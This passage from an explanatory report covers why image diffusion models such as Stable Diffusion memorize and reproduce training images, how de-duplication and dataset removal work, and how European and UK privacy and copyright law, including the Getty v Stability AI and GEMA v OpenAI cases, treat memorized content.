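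The de-duplicated model also produces matches when people write their own prompts. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) ran 100,000 real user prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1 and compared the pictures with about 400 million training images. About 1.2% of the pictures had an SSCD similarity above 0.5. Some of these were false alarms caused by simple textures, but the search covered only about 40% of the training data, so it may also have missed matches. The same group's earlier figure of 1.88% for version 1.4 is not directly comparable, because that test used training captions as prompts and searched far fewer images.

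### Repeated captions

Somepalli and colleagues also investigated why Stable Diffusion copies some repeated images and not others. In 8 million neighbouring rows of LAION-2B, they found about 50 groups of at least 250 near-identical images. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 40 captions from each group. The model closely copied some of the images, but only from groups whose captions were also similar. Webster found the same pattern, with duplicates of copied images sharing a caption more often than duplicates of other heavily repeated images.

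To test whether captions cause the difference, Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small datasets with controlled duplication. In one set of models, each repeated image had the same caption every time. In another, it had up to 20 different captions written by a captioning program. As repetition increased, copying rose when the caption stayed the same but fell slightly when the captions varied.

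This fits the way the network learns, because each repetition of an image with the same caption strengthens the link between the two. With 20 captions, each link gets only a twentieth of the repetitions. The caption also has to single out the image. Models copied least when every image was captioned "An image" and most when each image had its own description. Unique captions made of random words fell in between, so a caption seems to lead to more copying if it also describes the picture.

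These experiments are the best evidence that captions matter, since the researchers changed the captions and kept the images the same. But the models were trained on their data about 160 times over (100,000 steps of 16 images on a dataset of 10,000), compared with a little over twice in Stable Diffusion's second training stage. The size of the effect could be quite different in a model trained from scratch on billions of images.

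Repetition and captions do not fully explain copying either, because some pictures seem to be easier to memorize than others even without deliberate duplication. Majhi and Bagchi trained two small models on the same 200 photographs from CIFAR-10, starting from different random numbers. One model copied 128 of the photographs and the other copied 130. Both copied the same 109, compared with 83 expected by chance.

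### The text embedding and guidance

Kim and No proposed a cause of copying unrelated to the dataset. Stable Diffusion 1.4 converts every prompt into 77 embeddings, one for each token (a word or part of a word). If a prompt is too short, the program fills the remaining places by repeating the end-of-text token. In CLIP, the embedding of this token summarizes the whole text, so a short prompt gives the image network dozens of near-copies of its summary.

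Kim and No blanked out different parts of the input for 458 prompts that reliably produce exact copies. They then measured how similar each new picture was to the one the model had produced before:

| Change to the input | SSCD similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| Blank the end token | 0.95 |
| Blank the words of the prompt | 0.42 |
| Fill the empty places with "!" | 0.14 |
| Blank the filler after the end token | 0.07 |

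Filling the empty places with exclamation marks hardly changed the quality of images generated from 1,500 ordinary prompts, so the low similarity is not just the result of a broken model.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a different text encoder, which already uses exclamation marks as filler instead of repeating the end token. Kim and No argue that this, more than de-duplication, is why version 2.1 makes almost no exact copies. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because version 2.1 changed both the data and the text encoder, and they did not train a model with only one of the changes. OpenAI did compare two models that differed only in de-duplication, and found that de-duplication eliminated the copies. The repeated end token also can't explain the template copies that Stable Diffusion 2 makes without it.

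Blocking the prompt that retrieves a memorized image also does not necessarily remove the image from the model. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested two methods that delete the weights thought to be responsible for copying. Before the deletion, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduced 98% of a set of memorized images from their captions. Afterwards it reproduced 20% with one method and none with the other. The researchers then adjusted the text embeddings directly, without being limited to real words, and recovered 99% and 72% of the images. The same number of adjustments recovered almost no images that the model had not memorized. Changing the filler may likewise stop a caption from retrieving an image that is still in the model.

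*Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024) suggests that guidance, which is normally used to generate pictures, may cause copying. At each step, the program predicts the noise with and without the prompt and multiplies the difference, often by 7.5, so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. For memorized prompts this difference is unusually large, so guidance pushes the picture strongly towards the training image. Delaying or reversing the guidance can reduce copying. But copying can occur without guidance, since Sharma and Martiniani recovered memorized images with an empty prompt.

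### Tests of newer generators

Most of the 2026 research still tests versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022. Kowalczuk and colleagues used version 1.4, and Kim and No used 1.4 and 2.1. *Broken Memories* (2026) tests 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, and *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) tests 1.4 and 2.0. Joo, Kim and colleagues also tested DeepFloyd IF in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2026). They reduced template copying in that model by changing how strongly the network responds to different parts of the prompt.

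Researchers keep using the old models because there are lists of prompts known to make them copy training images. Kowalczuk and colleagues write that Stable Diffusion 1.4 is the only model with a comprehensive public list. Kim and No noted in May 2026 that nobody had systematically examined Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX, two newer models, although Hong and colleagues had tried their search on Stable Diffusion 3.

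The few tests of other models are hard to compare with the earlier tests. Daras, Dimakis and Daskalakis (2024), in *Consistent Diffusion Meets Tweedie*, covered large parts of LAION images and had Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 model, fill them in. It restored some images almost perfectly, which suggests that it had memorized them. This is not extraction, because the researchers gave the model part of each image.

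*MMDT* (2025) compared several generators, including DALL·E 3, and ranked Stable Diffusion 2 as the one that memorized most. It found mostly memorized concepts, such as a famous painting or the Getty Images watermark, and relatively little copying at the pixel level. Its ranking may therefore be compatible with Webster, who found far fewer copies from version 2 than from version 1. De-duplication would not remove a watermark that appears on thousands of different photographs.

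None of these studies tests a generator released in 2025 or 2026, so they cannot show how often current models copy their training images.

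## Consequences for dataset curation, privacy and copyright (2023 to December 2026)

OpenAI's comparison of two DALL·E 2 models suggests that removing duplicates before training can stop most exact copying without making the pictures worse. But de-duplication keeps one image from each group of duplicates, so it does not help a patient who wants a medical photograph removed from the dataset or a photographer who never agreed to the use of a picture.

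### How much to remove

Anyone de-duplicating a dataset has to decide how similar two images must be before one of them goes. A looser standard removes more, including pictures that are not really copies:

| What the program compares | What it finds | What it misses or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Links | The same address listed twice | The same file at another address |
| File hashes (fingerprints of a file's bytes) | Identical files | Any copy that a website has resized or recompressed |
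| Overall appearance | Near-duplicates | Templates, such as one room with many different carpets |
| Content, using embeddings and a loose threshold | Different pictures of much the same thing | Useful variety, since many of these pictures are not copies |

De-duplicating by content can remove more of LAION-2B than the 30% that Webster and colleagues flagged as duplicates. The best-known method of this kind is SemDeDup, which Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues introduced in 2023. Like OpenAI's de-duplication for DALL·E 2, it sorts the images into groups and looks for duplicates only within each group. It counts two images as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above a chosen threshold, and keeps one image from each set of duplicates.

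Comparing n images only within k groups of equal size takes about n²/(2k) comparisons instead of n²/2. For 440 million images and 50,000 groups, the number falls from 97 quadrillion to about 2 trillion.

Abbas and colleagues tested the method on 440 million image-caption pairs from LAION. They removed half of the pairs, trained CLIP models on the rest, and found that the models recognized images almost as well after half the training. The result shows how much of the data was redundant for recognition, but CLIP models don't generate images, so it doesn't show how much an image generator trained on the reduced set would copy.

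Developers of generators have adopted deduplication. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), which describes NVIDIA's video generators, reports that deduplication removed about 30% of the training videos. The developers did this partly to make memorization less likely, and when two videos matched, they kept the higher-resolution one.

The similarity threshold for removing duplicates is hard to choose. *CuraWeb* (2026), a paper on web text, found groups of up to hundreds of thousands of documents, and in the worst group 99.96% were duplicates. But a fixed cutoff, such as a cosine similarity of 0.95, also removed useful technical documents near the boundary. The paper's alternative is a weighted vote on pairs with a similarity between 0.90 and 1.

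Image datasets probably have the same problem. A loose threshold might catch the carpet sellers' images of rooms that de-duplication missed in Stable Diffusion 2, but it would also discard many unrelated photographs of similar rooms. Searching for repeated parts of images might avoid this, but would require many more comparisons.

### Removing a picture from the dataset

If a photograph is on 50 websites, deleting one link from LAION-2B leaves up to 49 others, and a model can still train on them. Finding the other copies takes the same tools as de-duplication, but the program then has to delete every copy instead of keeping one.

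LAION has removed material on a large scale once, after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to known or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a replacement, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. According to LAION (2024), child-protection organizations supplied about 16 million hashes of links and files, which it compared with hashes of LAION-5B's own links and images. This let LAION remove 2,236 links without opening any of them. Altered copies may have remained, because an exact hash matches only identical files.

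LAION also removed links from Human Rights Watch's lists of 399 that might expose private information about children. It confirmed the problem for only some of them but removed every listed link it found in the dataset. Because LAION matched by link, copies of the same photographs at other addresses could have remained.

LAION did not de-duplicate Re-LAION-5B. It described filters for illegal and sexual content but none for repeated images. The stricter of the two versions dropped about 61 million rows from the English part of the dataset. Even if all those rows had been duplicates, more than 600 million of the duplicates that Webster and colleagues estimated would remain.

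### Privacy

All the images that Carlini and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion came from the public web. Anyone could have found the portrait of Ann Graham Lotz with a search engine, so extracting it revealed nothing secret.

People do not always choose which photographs of them appear on the web. In September 2022 the news site Ars Technica reported that an artist had found two photographs of her face in LAION-5B. A doctor had taken them in 2013 for her medical file, and she had consented only to that use. The doctor died in 2018, and the photographs somehow reached the web. Ars Technica found thousands of similar patient photographs in the dataset.

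If a website takes a picture down, LAION's link to it stops working, but this doesn't change models that have already trained on the picture, including copies that people have downloaded. A model that memorized the picture may become one of the few remaining sources of it.

The extraction experiments suggest that the risk of extraction is low for most private photographs, because few have hundreds of duplicates. But Imagen reproduced a few images that had no duplicates, so de-duplication alone cannot guarantee privacy.

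European data-protection law applies to a model if the model itself contains personal data. The data-protection commissioner of Hamburg argued in July 2024 that language models do not, because they store only statistical relationships between fragments of words. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected any such general rule in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. In the Board's view, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

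- someone identifies, from the model, a person whose data went into it
- someone obtains that person's data by querying the model, whether or not they mean to

Regulators have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They decide case by case. The Board advised them to look at how the developer selected the training data and how it tested the model against attacks such as extraction and membership inference.

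Stable Diffusion 1.4 would probably fail this test, since many of the images that researchers extracted from it show recognizable people. A model trained on de-duplicated data would be more likely to pass, but its developer would still need evidence from extraction tests. Extraction also keeps requiring less computation, as Webster's search showed.

The Board also gave developers a reason to make their models anonymous. Data-protection law does not apply to the later use of a truly anonymous model, even if the developer trained it on unlawfully processed data. In July 2025 the French regulator, CNIL, followed up with practical recommendations. It expects developers to analyse whether their models contain personal data, generally by trying to extract some, and to document the result.

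### Copyright in training and in outputs

Copyright law raises three separate questions about an image generator: whether the developer may copy pictures to train it, whether a picture it generates infringes, and whether the model weights are themselves a copy.

Training involves copying images whether or not the model memorizes them. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), heard in the High Court of England and Wales, Stability AI confirmed that it had stored every training image on rented servers and made temporary copies in the memory of its graphics processors. De-duplication hardly affects this copying, since a developer has to download even a picture that appears only once.

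In the United States, whether such copying is lawful usually depends on the fair use exception, which courts apply partly by considering the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. The courts had not settled the matter by November 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). Two federal judges in California found in June 2025 that training language models was fair use. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against a company that had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

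The EU's text and data mining exception lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has reserved that right. Germany's Federal Court of Justice is reportedly due to rule on 17 December 2026 in a photographer's case against LAION, which concerns the making of the dataset, not memorization.

Extraction is most directly relevant to copyright claims about a model's outputs. An output that matches a protected photograph almost pixel for pixel is strong evidence of copying, and the only remaining dispute may be over who is responsible. An AI company can argue that the user caused the copy by choosing the prompt. That argument is stronger if the user had to enter an exact training caption hundreds of times than if an ordinary prompt, such as a person's name, was enough.

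### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the use of its pictures. By the end of the trial in June 2025, Getty had dropped its claims about training and outputs. It had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and Stability had blocked the prompts that Getty said produced infringing pictures. In a later ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ordered that the record show how Getty had abandoned these claims, so that nobody could suggest the court had decided them.

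Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned Stable Diffusion's weights. Under UK law, an imported article is an "infringing copy" if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model met this definition because making it had involved copying Getty's photographs. It did not argue that the weights contained those photographs.

On 4 November 2025, the judge accepted part of the argument. She agreed that an article does not have to be a physical object, so a downloaded file can be an infringing copy. But she ruled that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point. In an earlier case, *Sony v Ball*, a memory chip had counted as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second in which it held a copied computer game. In her view, Stable Diffusion's weights had never held Getty's pictures, even briefly. Exposure to the pictures during training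 had changed the weights, but that was not enough to make them an infringing copy.

The technical evidence was less one-sided than this outcome suggests. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images that are nearly identical to a training image or derived from one in whole or in part. According to a technical primer agreed for the case, the "presumed primary cause" of memorization is duplication, in combination with unusual patterns that the network cannot easily represent together with others. The primer's definition of duplication included training on the same data too many times. This explanation matches most of the research but omits the effect of captions.

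Thomas Brox, one of the experts, compared LAION-5B, at about 220 terabytes, with the 3.44-gigabyte file that holds the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 1.4. The file is about 64,000 times smaller, so it cannot contain all the training images, but it could easily contain a few. A hundred compressed photographs of 50 kilobytes each would take 5 megabytes, or 0.15% of the file.

The judge wrote that there was no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorized any of Getty's works, and Getty had not claimed that it had. The High Court therefore did not decide whether the model's weights hold a copy of an image it has memorized. The copyright owner of an image that Carlini and colleagues extracted could bring such evidence.

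Getty won part of its trade mark claim because some versions of Stable Diffusion put its watermarks on newly generated pictures. For version 2, the developers filtered watermarked images out of the training data. Getty could not make that version produce an iStock watermark, which the judge took as a sign that the filter had at least partly worked.

On 16 December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Mills & Reeve, a law firm, expected the appeal judges to also consider whether Stable Diffusion contains copies of Getty's works. But Taylor Wessing (2026), another firm, pointed out that Getty had never alleged this at trial, so the court would not address it.

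The appeal was due to begin in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. No judgment appears to have followed by early December. The law firm Slaughter and May noted in *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* that if Getty wins, the judges will also have to decide whether making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright. A developer could then be liable for distributing a model in the UK even if the model had memorized nothing, so de-duplicating the training data would be no defence.

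### Whether model weights can be a copy

A week after the Getty decision, a regional court in Munich reached a different result for text. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the model's weights contained the lyrics, even though they took the form of probabilities and could only be read with a computer. It also found that the text and data mining exception did not cover this storage, because storing a whole work goes beyond analysing it. The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs as well, as Ives, Houston and Barker explained in *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*.

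The two decisions apply different laws, but much of the difference between them comes from the evidence. GEMA showed that the model could reproduce its members' lyrics, while Getty offered no comparable proof for its photographs. Under the English judge's rule that an infringing copy must at some point contain a copy, a claim over a memorized image would still be possible.

The EU's highest court has not ruled on the question. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026), a Hungarian publisher's case about news articles and Google's Gemini chatbot. He considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He still discussed them, including the status of the trained model, but warned that some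 of his views were provisional. In his view, training a language model on protected works involves reproducing them. This case and the Munich case both concern text, so neither settles how EU law treats image generators.

US courts have not yet decided whether a model's weights are a copy of a work the model has memorized, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) by Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist at Yale. They predict that under current law judges will most likely take a functional approach, in which a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They find this approach unsatisfying as policy. Lemley discloses that he has represented defendants in several of the cases they discuss, including the Stable Diffusion case, and that he had no clients as of July 2026.

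If applied to images, their test would probably cover the Lotz portrait, which appears when someone types her name, but it might not cover a picture that takes 10,000 cycles of adding and removing noise to recover.

Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann had earlier made the best case for a broader rule in *The Files are in the Computer* (2025). They argued that memorization happens during training, and that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it whether or not anyone prompts the model to produce it. US law supports this reading to some extent, since it defines a copy as an object from which people can perceive or reproduce a work, directly or with the help of a machine, and does not require that this be easy.

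The research on Stable Diffusion also supports this view, since Kowalczuk and colleagues could still recover most memorized images after captions no longer retrieved them. Under a test based on ease of extraction, the same file could become a copy when somebody publishes a better attack. But a user who adjusts the text embeddings enough might force a model to produce a picture it never memorized, and then the copy would come from the user. A court could guard against this by asking for a control like that of Kowalczuk and colleagues, who tried the same attack on images the model had not memorized.

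The answer matters most for models that anyone can download, because each download would make another copy of every memorized work. The High Court found that people in the UK had downloaded later versions of Stable Diffusion many times, perhaps millions. Stability had retired all the relevant versions by December 2025, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Andersen v Stability AI

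The main US case on Stable Diffusion may eventually test these arguments. Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023, about two weeks before Carlini and colleagues published their results. They later added Runway, which helped develop the model. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the first complaint in October 2023, including the claim that training alone made the model an infringing derivative work.

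The artists' amended complaint drew more on research on memorization. When Judge Orrick let the main copyright claims proceed in August 2024, he referred to academic work showing that image generators can sometimes reproduce training images. He was deciding only whether the claims were plausible enough to continue. The artists may still have to show that the model copied their own works, and extracting other people's pictures does not prove that.

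Opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). On 29 September 2027 the judge will hear arguments on whether the artists can sue on behalf of a larger group and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. He has not set a trial date.
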